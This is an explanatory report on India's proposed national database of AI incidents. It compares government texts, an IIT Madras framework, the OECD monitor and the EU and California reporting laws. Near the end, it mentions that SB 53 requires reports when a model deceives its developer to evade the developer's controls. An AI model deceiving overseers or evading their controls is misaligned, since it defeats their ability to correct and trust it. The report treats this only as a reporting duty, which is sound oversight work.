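# India's Proposed National Database of AI Incidents

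## What the January 2025 report and the November 2025 guidelines propose

An AI incident database is a collection of records about events in which an AI system led to harm. The records use a common format that covers which system was involved, what went wrong, who was harmed and how badly, so that people who build, buy or regulate similar systems can search them for patterns. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls that the aviation and nuclear power industries already recorded their failures systematically in 2018, when work began on what became the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Companies using AI had no such shared record and kept repeating the same mistakes.

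Advisers to the Indian government have twice proposed a national database of AI incidents. A subcommittee recommended one in its "Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development", which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released for comment in January 2025. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY issued on 5 November 2025, contain a much-altered version of the proposal, according to a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Both documents are non-binding advice.

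The case for a database comes from how India has chosen to govern AI. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* say that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can deal with many of the risks, that voluntary measures can help with emerging ones, and that India needs no separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". That conclusion depends on the assessment, and the guidelines say India still needs to collect empirical data on what types of harm occur there, how AI contributes, and when and why the harm happens. They also say that some voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matures, and advise regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". Without records of harm, regulators would probably struggle to know when or where to tighten the rules.

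### Who wrote the two texts

The subcommittee was formed on 9 November 2023 and worked under an advisory group chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. The subcommittee's chair was Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, an engineering university. According to Hindustan Times' *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025), NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had already recommended a similar database in 2021.

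Public consultation on the report closed on 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them and write the final text. Ravindran chaired this committee too, and two other subcommittee members, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, sat on it alongside several ministry officials. The differences between the two versions therefore at least partly reflect the same people changing their minds.

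### The January version

The subcommittee recommended that a Technical Secretariat "establish, house, and operate" the database (quoted in full by Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha, 2025, in *The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations*). The Secretariat would be a new advisory body inside MeitY, with officials on loan from other departments and regulators and experts from universities and industry. The subcommittee also suggested examining whether the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), which receives reports of cybersecurity incidents, could maintain the database under the Secretariat's guidance.

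RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) quotes the subcommittee's recommendation that, in the initial stages, the database "should receive reports from public sector organisations deploying AI ...", including those that do so through partnerships with private firms. Private entities "should also be encouraged to voluntarily report". Hindustan Times wrote that public bodies would report "mandatorily", a word that does not appear in the quoted recommendation. The newspaper may have inferred it from the contrast with "voluntarily", which does suggest that the subcommittee expected more of public bodies than of companies. But "should receive" does not establish a duty with a deadline and a penalty. The subcommittee also advised against making the Secretariat a statutory authority at that stage, so the Secretariat would have had no legal power of its own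 to demand reports.

On penalties the subcommittee was more explicit. Reporting protocols should ensure confidentiality and focus on "harm mitigation, not fault finding". The database "should not be started as an enforcement tool", and its objective should not be to penalise people who report. This is weaker protection than it may sound. The same passage takes it as given that the law will deal with unlawful activity, so an agency that reported its own unlawful use of an AI system would gain no immunity by reporting it. (And "started" leaves room for the database to become an enforcement tool later.)

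An agency was supposed to report nearly anything that went wrong. The subcommittee's list of possible AI incidents extended beyond cyber incidents to malfunctions, discriminatory outcomes, unexpected emergent behaviour, system failures, privacy violations and physical safety problems.

### The November version

The drafting committee replaced the single repository with a federated database. A central national system would "query and collect data from smaller, local databases", which sectoral regulators or other authorised entities would keep. This works only if every local database follows the same schema, the fixed list of fields that each record must contain. For example, the Reserve Bank of India might keep records of AI failures in banking, and a health authority might keep records of failures in hospitals. If both use the same fields for the type of harm and its cause, an official can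 ask the central system how often an AI system wrongly refused someone a service and get an answer that covers both sectors. If they don't, somebody has to reconcile the records by hand. The committee did not specify the fields, who would write them, or who would authorise the other entities.

Under the November guidelines, public and private organisations, regulators and individuals would submit reports. The guidelines drop the January report's plan to begin with the public sector, which had hinted at an obligation to report. The committee uses the word "encourage" throughout. Organisations would report under protocols that protect confidentiality, without the threat of penalties.

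That last promise is harder to keep in the federated design than in the January one. The regulators who may keep the local databases also enforce the law in their sectors, and elsewhere in the guidelines MeitY's committee tells regulators to ensure that the law can be enforced where the use of an AI system has broken it. A bank that files a report with its own regulator therefore gives evidence to the body that can punish it. The committee set no rule on whether a regulator may act on what it learns from such reports. A compliance lawyer would probably want to see one before advising a client to report anything serious.

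For national security, the committee also wanted incident databases to include classified threat intelligence about AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and "hybrid threats", provided that the agencies involved communicate and store it securely. CERT-In's existing reporting channels would help monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. Law enforcement agencies could work with the government's AI Safety Institute, which does research and testing, on how to use incident reports to protect telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants. A database that holds both citizens' complaints about chatbots and classified intelligence needs different levels of access for different users, but the guidelines don't set these out.

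The committee also recommended that every organisation deploying AI run a grievance system, where people can report harm and expect a response within a reasonable time. It wanted these systems kept separate from the database, which makes sense because complainants want a remedy and the database offers none. But complaints are likely to be the most plentiful evidence of everyday harm, and under the committee's scheme a company analyses them to improve its own product. The company has no obligation to report patterns of complaints to the database.

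The guidelines devote two sentences to what happens to a report after it arrives. Reports feed into "threat analysis", which helps policymakers to spot emerging risks, understand patterns of harm and strengthen oversight. The committee called this a structured feedback loop and expected it to form "over time". The loop includes no step for investigating individual incidents or for sending findings back to the organisation that reported. The subcommittee had, however, written in January that the lessons should flow back into "the ecosystem".

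| | January 2025 report | November 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Technical Secretariat inside MeitY, perhaps with CERT-In maintaining the records | No named body for the central system; regulators or authorised entities for local databases |
| Structure | One repository | Central system that queries local databases |
| Who reports | Public bodies first; private firms voluntarily | Organisations, regulators and individuals, all voluntarily |
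| Penalties | Not an enforcement tool at the start; ordinary law still applies | No threat of penalties for reporting; ordinary law still applies |
| CERT-In | Possible keeper of the repository | Existing channels help to monitor AI weaknesses in critical sectors |

The biggest change, shown by the empty place in the first row, is that the November guidelines give no body the Technical Secretariat's job of running the database. They propose an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. They also list ten functions for the AI Safety Institute, including risk assessments, draft standards, training and work abroad. Running the incident database is not among the functions listed for any of the three. MeitY is the natural default because it is the "nodal ministry" for AI, but that is an inference. *AI Incident Reporting*,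 from Ravindran's research centre at IIT Madras, CeRAI, addresses this gap. It examines who is responsible for acknowledging and managing AI incidents and recommends a governance structure for a reporting system.

### Two definitions of an AI incident

The guidelines define the thing to be counted twice, and the definitions do not match.

In its passage on incident reporting, the committee adopted the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to a specific harm". The harm may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The glossary instead defines an AI incident as an event in which a system malfunctions, produces unintended outcomes or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing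 harm or violating legal rights".

The glossary entry is wider than the OECD definition about harm but narrower about causes. If a hospital system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time, the result is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but hurt nobody. The glossary entry covers it, at least on the natural reading of "potentially", but the OECD definition doesn't, because no harm followed. If a man uses an image generator to make a sexual deepfake of a colleague, the OECD definition covers the case because the use of an AI system led to harm. The glossary entry arguably doesn't, because the generator did not malfunction and nothing unpredictable happened. One could reply that the developer never intended such an image, but that stretches the meaning of "unintended". Leaving out such cases would be odd for a committee that singled out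 deepfakes of women as an acute problem.

The case for using the OECD's definition is stronger, because it appears in the passage that proposes the database and the formal recommendation is for a mechanism through which people "report harm". The glossary entry seems to derive from the January list, which includes malfunctions and emergent behaviour. There is still a good case for including near misses. The error the nurse caught reveals the same software fault that a death would have revealed, and a government that wants to identify "emerging risks" would presumably want to know about the fault before it kills someone. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reviews definitions that differ on this point. A version of the OECD's requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database's includes events of "near harm".

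In a federated system, this mismatch could distort comparisons between sectors. If the financial regulator followed the glossary and the health authority followed the OECD, the central system would include near misses from banks but none from hospitals, and banking would look more dangerous than it is.

### The action plan

The guidelines end their recommendations with a three-stage plan. In the short term, the government is to "prepare the groundwork" for the database and for grievance mechanisms, with infrastructure for incident reporting as the expected outcome. In the medium term, it is to "operationalise" the national database with "localised reporting and feedback loops". The plan gives no calendar date for either stage and assigns neither task to a particular agency. The 9-to-12-month period mentioned in the guidelines is part of a schedule that MeitY may publish for other measures,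 such as transparency reports and self-certification.

The order of the steps is also a little strange. The committee's main argument for the database was that it would inform a risk classification framework suited to India. But the plan puts that framework in the short term, along with proposals for legal amendments, and the working database in the medium term. The first framework will therefore have to be written without evidence from the database. This may not be a serious problem, since the committee wanted periodic reviews, which could use the database to correct the framework.

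### What respondents said, and whether the November text answered them

The US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business association, was among the readers of the January report who did not object to the database. Its briefing on the report made one remark about the database, noting that the purpose was to encourage reporting and not to penalise those who report. The November guidelines kept that purpose.

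Others questioned how new the problems were. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), from a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that machine learning has been in use for 30 years and that many of the concerns people attribute to AI are characteristic of digital technology. Rautray (2025), in a law firm commentary titled *AI Governance Guidelines*, complained that the subcommittee had never explained why existing rules on data breaches and cyber incidents fall short. The complaint was fair, but the gap isn't hard to find. Those rules mostly cover the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, unauthorised access and disrupted services. A lending model can turn down sound applicants from poor districts even when its data is intact and its network is secure.

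RegHorizon asked for details of the incident categories, point of contact, standard procedures, and consequences of reporting late or not at all. It warned against over-reporting, under-reporting, and making firms report the same event to several authorities. Local databases under sectoral regulators could reduce this duplication if a report to one regulator reaches the central system without a second filing. The other details RegHorizon requested are still missing. RegHorizon also worried that a secretariat under MeitY's supervision might treat government systems more leniently than private ones, and suggested oversight by an independent body drawn from universities, civil society, industry and the legislature. The drafting committee dropped the secretariat and did not adopt the proposal for an independent body.

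Mohandas and colleagues at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, pointed out that a database of incidents records harm that has already happened, so it cannot replace assessing a system before deployment. They proposed starting with a map of the risks that researchers, civil society and international organisations had already identified. The committee listed six categories of risk from the literature and recommended a risk assessment framework, but it did not require anyone to assess a system before deployment.

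They also doubted that public bodies would make good first reporters. A government department usually buys its AI systems and may not understand them well enough to recognise what has gone wrong. Opening the database to everyone reduces the dependence on such departments. It does not help a department that suspects a fault get the relevant information from its supplier, and the guidelines do not require the supplier to provide it for an incident report.

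The Centre's last request was that the database be open to research institutions and civil society organisations, as the OECD's own incident monitor is. The November guidelines invite "individuals" and "organisations" to report, which is broad enough to include both groups, but they do not settle who may read the records. A January 2026 white paper from the Principal Scientific Adviser, reported by New Kerala, names researchers and civil society as contributors of reports. The Centre's comparison with the OECD monitor suggests that it wanted these groups to be able to study the records as well.

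## How the database could work: the IIT Madras discussion paper

Neither government text explains what should happen between someone noticing a harm and an official reading about it. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) describes much of that process in about 90 pages. Geetha Raju, a policy analyst at CeRAI, and Ravindran drew on existing databases and standards and on interviews with experts they do not name.

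The paper has some official weight, because Ravindran's drafting committee cited it in the November guidelines before it was published. The committee's federated design also closely matches the paper's. But CeRAI launched it as a discussion paper, and it is not government policy. The committee left out the paper's most demanding parts: an independent ombudsman, compulsory reports and fines. So the paper is probably a better guide to the options the committee had than to the government's plans.

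The experts advised starting small, with a database that would only aggregate incidents. It would later become a monitor, and eventually a "controller/regulator". Raju and Ravindran don't say what would trigger each change.

### A failed face scan, step by step

Raju and Ravindran's process has six steps: identification, reporting, assessment, publication, response and resolution. One of their examples, face recognition for elderly pensioners in rural areas, is a good test of the process. Suppose a state welfare department pays pensions only after an app matches each pensioner's face to a stored photograph. After an update, the app rejects 14 of the 60 pensioners in one village, and their payments stop.

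Someone first has to identify this as an AI incident, and the pensioners may know only that a clerk turned them away after using a phone. Raju and Ravindran therefore propose a register called Public Sector AI Watch, which would list the AI systems that government bodies use on the public, with their specifications and known limitations. A local journalist could look up the app there if the register's access rules allowed it. If the journalist then published a story, the incident could be added to the database without anyone filing a report, because software would also collect incidents from news articles, court filings, research and other databases.

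For the second step, reporting, the design has four channels, which would open in this order:

1. Closed community: the database's own team files incidents that it has found or that whistleblowers and trusted developers have passed on.
2. Mandatory: developers, deployers and providers of high-risk systems must report every incident.
3. Voluntary: organisations with low-risk and medium-risk systems may report, as may individuals.
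4. Citizen: journalists, civil society groups and adult members of the public report what they have experienced or observed.

Starting with trusted reporters gives the team time to fix its forms and procedures before the public sends in reports, some of which will be mistaken or fake. But the pensioners have to wait for the last stage, and until then their case depends on a news story or on someone inside the department. Raju and Ravindran also suggest a pilot in one critical sector, such as healthcare, finance or education, so welfare might come later still.

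Once the citizen channel opens, people could report through a website or a messaging app such as WhatsApp, in regional languages. For users like these pensioners the authors add toll-free voice lines and local helpers. Say a helper files a report by WhatsApp. The draft form could still get in the way. It marks photographs or videos as required, though the accompanying text says that a report needs no verifiable source. It is hard to see what a photograph of a failed face match would show. (The form needs an edit anyway: the options under "AI system type" are a copy of the options for how someone detected the incident.)

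To begin the assessment, an analyst checks whether the report is true and whether the incident is still going on. The analyst is supposed to set priorities by severity and impact, even where evidence is missing, and to classify the harm. The classification works well here because the paper's list of harms includes "Benefits/entitlements loss" and mentions pensions.

The severity scale works less well. Raju and Ravindran set thresholds only for physical harm:

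| Severity | Physical harm |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No injuries |
| Minor | Minor injuries |
| Substantial | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| Severe | 1 to 99 deaths |
| Catastrophic | 100 to 1 million deaths |
| AI disaster | More than 1 million deaths |

On this scale, fourteen people losing their only income counts as negligible harm. If one of them died for lack of medicine and someone could trace the death to the app, the case would be rated severe. The authors say that other kinds of harm need similar thresholds, but they don't supply any. A threshold for lost benefits might be based on the number of people affected, the share of their income that stopped and the number of weeks they went without it.

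A separate scale rates impact as low, medium, high or critical. For the functioning of the AI system, low means occasional wrong outputs that hardly affect users, and medium means a temporary disruption for some users. High means a malfunction that causes wrong decisions on a wide scale, and critical means total failure or dangerous behaviour. The village case looks medium if the analyst sees only one village, and high if the same update has rejected pensioners across the state. So the rating depends on how many reports come in and whether the team counts them. The form is supposed to flag similar incidents to prevent redundant reports. This saves work but could hide the scale of a failure if the team discards the duplicates.

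An editor then standardises the language and removes personal details, and a manager approves the entry or asks for more information.

At publication, the team emails the reporter an acknowledgement within "N" days. Someone who reported by WhatsApp because they have no email address would not receive it. The system also sends an Incident Note to the "responsible entity" (the organisation accountable for the AI system) and to the sector's regulator. The public entry conceals the identities of the reporter and the responsible entity, so that organisations can be candid without fearing for their reputations.

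The next step partly undoes that protection, because within "M" days the responsible entity should publish an alert about the incident on its own website, where anyone can match it to the anonymous entry. A footnote describes these disclosures as voluntary, so it is unclear how firm the requirement is. Within "M+K" days, the entity should also send the database team and the regulator a Response Note giving the cause (if known), the number of people affected, the cost and the remedy. Here, the remedy might be for the welfare department to withdraw the update and accept paper certificates in the meantime. The regulator can add comments, orders or penalties to the note, but a state welfare pension probably has no sector regulator. Where a sector has no regulator, Raju and Ravindran would involve "the respective department", which in this case could be the department that runs the app.

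In the last step, resolution, the database team reviews the response and updates the record. The team and the regulator would still have to agree on the conditions for closing or reopening a case. The Response Note has no field for whether the pensioners got their missed payments. To seek those payments, they would need to use the paper's separate complaints process, which starts with the department and allows an appeal at national level.

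The discussion paper gives no values for N, M and K. It proposes that deadlines depend on severity and impact, and follow existing law where possible, citing the 72-hour limit for reporting breaches of personal data. Neither rule gives a deadline for the village's case, because the app leaked no data and there is no severity threshold for a lost pension. A better guide is the paper's discussion of nH Predict, an algorithm that American insurers used to deny care to elderly patients. The paper argues that a case like that calls for a rapid, mandatory response, such as restricting the algorithm and reimbursing the people affected. Two working days is an obvious candidate for N, since CERT-In acknowledges cybersecurity reports within that time.

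### Should anyone have to report?

Under Raju and Ravindran's design, organisations must report incidents from high-risk systems, and sector regulators may fine those responsible or take a system out of use. The drafting committee preferred voluntary reports without the threat of penalties.

The paper's reporting categories come from *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study compared reporting systems in American healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary systems miss most incidents. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports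 from the state.

That is a ratio of about 63 to 1, though it probably overstates the effect of compulsion. The voluntary system collected only "sentinel events", which end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's category was probably wider. Dixon and Frase's figures for cars have a similar weakness. Between 2016 and 2021, the American road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems. After it ordered companies to report such crashes in 2021, it recorded 522 in less than two years. The first figure counts investigated crashes and the second counts reported ones, and the number of these cars on the road was growing. Still, mandatory reporting produced more records in both comparisons, and the gaps are too large for these differences to explain easily.

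Under-reporting would be a serious problem for this database in particular, because the committee wants it to show which harms occur in India and how often. A voluntary database mostly shows which organisations are willing to report incidents. Raju and Ravindran give the example of an application running in ten regions where only four or five report incidents. An official would be wrong to treat the lack of reports from the other regions as evidence of safety.

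The best opposing argument is that companies risk incriminating themselves by reporting, a risk the paper's fines would increase. The paper proposes fines for incidents but none for failing to report them. A company that reports a serious failure therefore risks a fine that it could avoid by keeping quiet, unless somebody else finds out.

Mandatory reporting could also discourage companies from looking for failures. A lender may discover that its model rejects creditworthy borrowers from one district only if it analyses the model's decisions, and a duty to report whatever it finds gives it a reason not to. Dixon and Frase's evidence comes largely from events that are hard to miss, such as car crashes and operations on the wrong patient. I expect their evidence to apply fairly well to a hospital system that recommends a fatal dose, but badly to a biased lending model.

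Supporters also argue that voluntary measures cost less to administer and can produce evidence for later rules. CeRAI lists both among the aims of self-regulation in an April 2025 paper, which the November guidelines also cite.

Dixon and Frase recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Mandatory reporting alone would miss incidents outside its legal scope, and they think a voluntary option might reduce resistance to the mandatory one. This seems the better course for India too, provided that the government changes the incentives, which it could do by punishing failure to report and treating prompt reports leniently. Leniency has some precedent. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India has recommended tolerance for first-time or one-off AI errors in finance, and the drafting committee noted this while insisting on the rule of law.

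There is a more basic obstacle. A duty that applies to "high-risk" systems needs an official definition of high risk, and India has no such classification, as Raju and Ravindran acknowledge in a footnote. So the duty has to wait for a classification that is itself supposed to draw on the reports. The order of the channels makes this worse, because the mandatory channel opens before the voluntary and citizen channels, which could supply the evidence without any classification. (The paper is also inconsistent about the scope of the duty. One recommendation extends it to organisations that use AI in their daily work, while the process leaves low-risk and medium-risk systems to voluntary reporting.)

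One option is to open the voluntary and citizen channels first. Another is to base the duty to report on what happened instead of on the type of system. The paper's glossary already defines a "serious AI incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A duty to report those incidents would not require a list of high-risk systems, but someone would have to decide whether a case such as the fourteen lost pensions is serious.

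### Who would run the database

Raju and Ravindran describe the database's host in three ways. They call for an independent ombudsman body in their recommendations, propose a board under the IndiaAI Mission in their chapter on governance, and suggest "a dedicated entity such as India's AI Safety Institute" in their introduction. They seem to regard these as versions of one idea, but the three would have quite different relationships with the government.

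An ombudsman would be the most independent option if a law protected its appointments and budget and let it demand records, but the paper specifies none of these provisions. An ombudsman would probably also take the longest to set up.

A board under the IndiaAI Mission would be easier to create, but it would belong to a programme whose main purpose is to get more people using AI. According to the November guidelines, the Mission had made more than 38,000 AI chips available at subsidised rates by August 2025 and was supporting four startups that build AI models. The guidelines also give MeitY, which oversees the Mission, the role of promoting AI adoption. The board's staff would sometimes have to publicise failures in systems that the Mission had helped pay for.

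The IndiaAI Safety Institute is part of the same Mission, so it is no more independent of the government. But it does not punish anyone, which might make companies more willing to talk to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, likewise treats the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory host as important. Raju and Ravindran's plan to turn the database into a regulator would remove this advantage, because a company deciding whether to report in the first stage would have to consider how the host might use the report in the third.

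Dixon and Frase want reports to go to an "independent external" organisation, and they count a government agency as one. By "independent" they mean independent of the organisation that reports. By that standard, a board under MeitY is independent of a bank and at some distance from a state's welfare department. If a central ministry ran the pension app, however, the deployer and the host would answer to the same government, and a damaging entry would embarrass both. Of the three hosts, only an ombudsman with legal protection could avoid this. Raju and Ravindran want government bodies to set an example by reporting their own incidents openly, but that relies on those bodies' goodwill.

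An independent host would still need access to evidence. Raju and Ravindran accept that the database team cannot directly access an AI system's logs and needs the deployer's help to verify some reports. Dixon and Frase recommend a separate agency to investigate significant incidents, and CSET repeats the recommendation in a follow-up on the contents of mandatory reports, because some facts are not apparent when a report comes in. In the pension case, the department and its supplier hold the records showing how many faces the app rejected after the update. Unless the host or an investigator can demand those records, the analyst has to ask the department for evidence of its own mistake.

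## How the proposal compares with the OECD monitor and other reporting systems

Two well-known catalogues of AI incidents avoid that problem by collecting what journalists, courts and members of the public have already disclosed, without asking the organisation at fault for evidence. Laws in the European Union and California require some companies to tell a public authority what went wrong. India's proposal also asks organisations to report on themselves, but does not require them to do so.

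### Catalogues built from public information

The larger catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Nobody files reports with it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the raw material comes from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day involve AI, and language models sort them:

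1. A small model (GPT-4o mini) reads a summary of each event and discards those that look irrelevant.
2. A larger model (GPT-4o) labels the rest as incidents, where harm occurred, as hazards, where it plausibly could, or as unrelated.
3. The models repeat the exercise on each article within the event, and the most common label wins. If an "incident" rests on three articles and the models call two of them hazards, it becomes a hazard.
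4. A third model (o3-mini) writes the title and summary and fills in the country, type of harm and so on, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The published method has no step at which a person checks an entry, and the OECD does not verify the articles. This makes the monitor fast. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,027 incidents and hazards on 15 November 2026, whereas the OECD had listed about 14,245 on 9 April. That is roughly 22 new entries a day. (The methodology page gives both 10 and 30 a day, in different places.)

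It also allows some strange entries. In April 2026 the monitor's models labelled the CIA's rescue of a pilot in Iran an AI incident, on the grounds that an AI system had helped to prevent harm. They did the same with a Turkish police operation against drug traffickers. In November they labelled a Microsoft outage an incident, although the company denied that AI had caused it.

Two Indian entries from 2026 have a different weakness, in that regulators would probably learn nothing from them. One records the government's approval of an autonomous rescue aircraft for the air force, and the other a grant of Rs 64.05 crore (about 640 million rupees) for intelligence satellites. Nothing had gone wrong in either case, though both are hazards under the OECD's definition if one reads "could plausibly lead to" harm generously.

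The OECD monitor can't record a harm that no news outlet covers, and it favours prominent outlets. The OECD accepts that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, after which new coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. This works better for a car crash than for a biased algorithm, which reporters may take months to investigate.

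Trends in the data need careful interpretation for the same reason. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. A theme's share may shrink only because editors have lost interest in it.

The AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, is smaller and slower because human editors decide which reports to include. Anyone can submit a report of an alleged harm or near harm. The highest incident number on its home page was 1697 on 21 September 2026. Editors added 148 incidents between May and July, or about 1.6 a day, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

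Human editors bring their own bias, as Atherton acknowledges. Atherton had already been searching Balkan news sources for the previous batch. After reading about AI-generated videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton went back through the local press for earlier cases, so that batch has at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and at least seven from India, which has more than 1.4 billion. These counts don't show that Kosovo has the bigger problem. The Indian incidents include a voice-cloning scam in Indore, a fake video of the finance minister promoting an investment, and a company law tribunal that reportedly relied on precedents an AI system had invented.

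A total for India from either catalogue would therefore mostly measure how much attention incidents receive. The nearest thing to a national count comes from undergraduates at IIIT Delhi, a technology institute, whose *Key Findings* cover 282 AI-related incidents in India from 2021 to 2026. Their *Research Methodology* calls the counts a lower bound, partly because the project misses incidents that only regional or non-English media reported. The project also uses its own criteria, so comparing its figure with the other two catalogues would be unwise.

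### The OECD's common format

The OECD has also written a form that any country can use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) began with 88 possible fields from four sources, including the monitor and the AI Incident Database. It kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

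- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The optional fields include the country, the date, the industry, the name of the AI system and the organisation that made or deployed it. Making these optional keeps the form manageable for members of the public, who may not know which company's software rejected their loan application. But a national database needs more required information, because an official who wants to find every failure of one product, or compare banking with healthcare, relies on fields that a reporter may leave blank. Perset and colleagues anticipated this problem and let countries make more of the fields mandatory.

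India had a part in developing the format it would be adopting. The paper's contributors include Abhishek Singh and Debashis Chakraborty for India, and the Global Partnership on AI, to which India belongs, approved the framework in December 2024. The framework's main weakness is that it has had little use. The OECD planned to test it by letting people submit incidents to the monitor, but was still developing that facility in December 2026.

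### Legal duties to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. High-risk uses include biometric identification, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and education. The Act's list of serious harms closely resembles Raju and Ravindran's glossary, but it includes any breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, while the glossary includes only serious breaches.

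A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Raju and Ravindran left the deadlines in their own design blank, and could adopt these or explain why theirs should differ.

The Act also specifies how deployers and providers must share and preserve information about a serious incident, and how authorities must respond. The Indian texts leave both questions open. Under the Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider, which must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must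 notify the European Commission of every serious incident.

There is little evidence so far about how well the reporting duty in Article 73 works. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, so even on that timetable authorities would have had only four months of reports by December 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Without those rules, the reporting duty has little to apply to. Raju and Ravindran note that the Commission had consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template.

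California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

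Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls, which the developer must report if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is close to a duty to report near misses, which the Indian committee's main definition leaves out.

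SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, a penalty that Raju and Ravindran's design lacks. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office must publish anonymised summaries, but the first is not due until 1 January 2027.

Neither law would help much with the harms that Indian newspapers describe. Of the seven Indian incidents in Atherton's batch, five involve fake images, voices or videos. None would qualify under SB 53, and few if any would under Article 73, because an ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system. McGregor says that both laws cover only the most serious cases, and that nobody has yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale.

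India's use of many foreign models creates a further difficulty. A developer might report a dangerous fault to authorities in California while Indian hospitals go on using the same model, and India could learn of the fault only from the news. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a government should take an incident beyond its own borders.

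### Does India need another database?

In its February 2025 comments to MeitY, the Internet Governance Project argued that many global bodies already maintain AI incident databases, and recommended drawing on "existing global resources instead of inventing new ones". The objection is reasonable, since a government that only wanted a list of AI incidents could download an existing one.

Raju and Ravindran surveyed seven existing databases and criticized them on several points. Four of these criticisms are relevant to the objection, and an Indian database would avoid some of them more easily than others.

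The proposal correctly criticizes automatic misclassification, as the pilot's rescue shows, but the criticism applies to the OECD monitor and not to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review entries. Analysts would check entries in the Indian database, but because it would also draw on the existing databases, they would receive the OECD's mistakes too. If the Indian database grew at the monitor's pace, they would have 22 entries a day to check before anyone in India had filed a report.

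The second criticism is that no existing database obliges companies to report, which leads to under-reporting. The Indian database would have the same problem, because the November 2025 guidelines make reporting voluntary. They give up what ought to be the best argument for a national database, which is that a government, unlike a charity, can require companies to report. The AI Incident Database was also meant to be the centre of a federation in which companies and governments shared their records, but after eight years this has not happened in the way McGregor hoped. McGregor blames liability, since lawyers for injured people could use a company's honest written account of a harm against it. MeitY's promise not to threaten penalties for reporting would not by itself stop a customer from suing.

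Raju and Ravindran also object that every database uses its own process, which makes the results difficult to combine. Definitions differ too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* quotes one from AIAAIC, another public repository, under which an incident is an event that "becomes public", a condition that the OECD's definition lacks. A shared schema would solve these problems within India, but a new Indian schema would add to them internationally unless it included the OECD's fields. The simplest course would be to take all 29, make more of them mandatory and add Indian ones. Raju and Ravindran's complaint that the OECD's form lacks technical detail about a system's design and intended use is partly fair. The form includes optional questions about whether the training data, the model or an unintended use played a part, but it allows only short answers.

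An Indian database's clearest advantage would be its sector detail. The existing catalogues record each incident's industry but lack the information a specialist would ask for, such as the dose a hospital system recommended or the share of a district's loan applications that a model refused. Sectoral regulators know which questions to ask, and under the federated design they could add those questions to the common fields.

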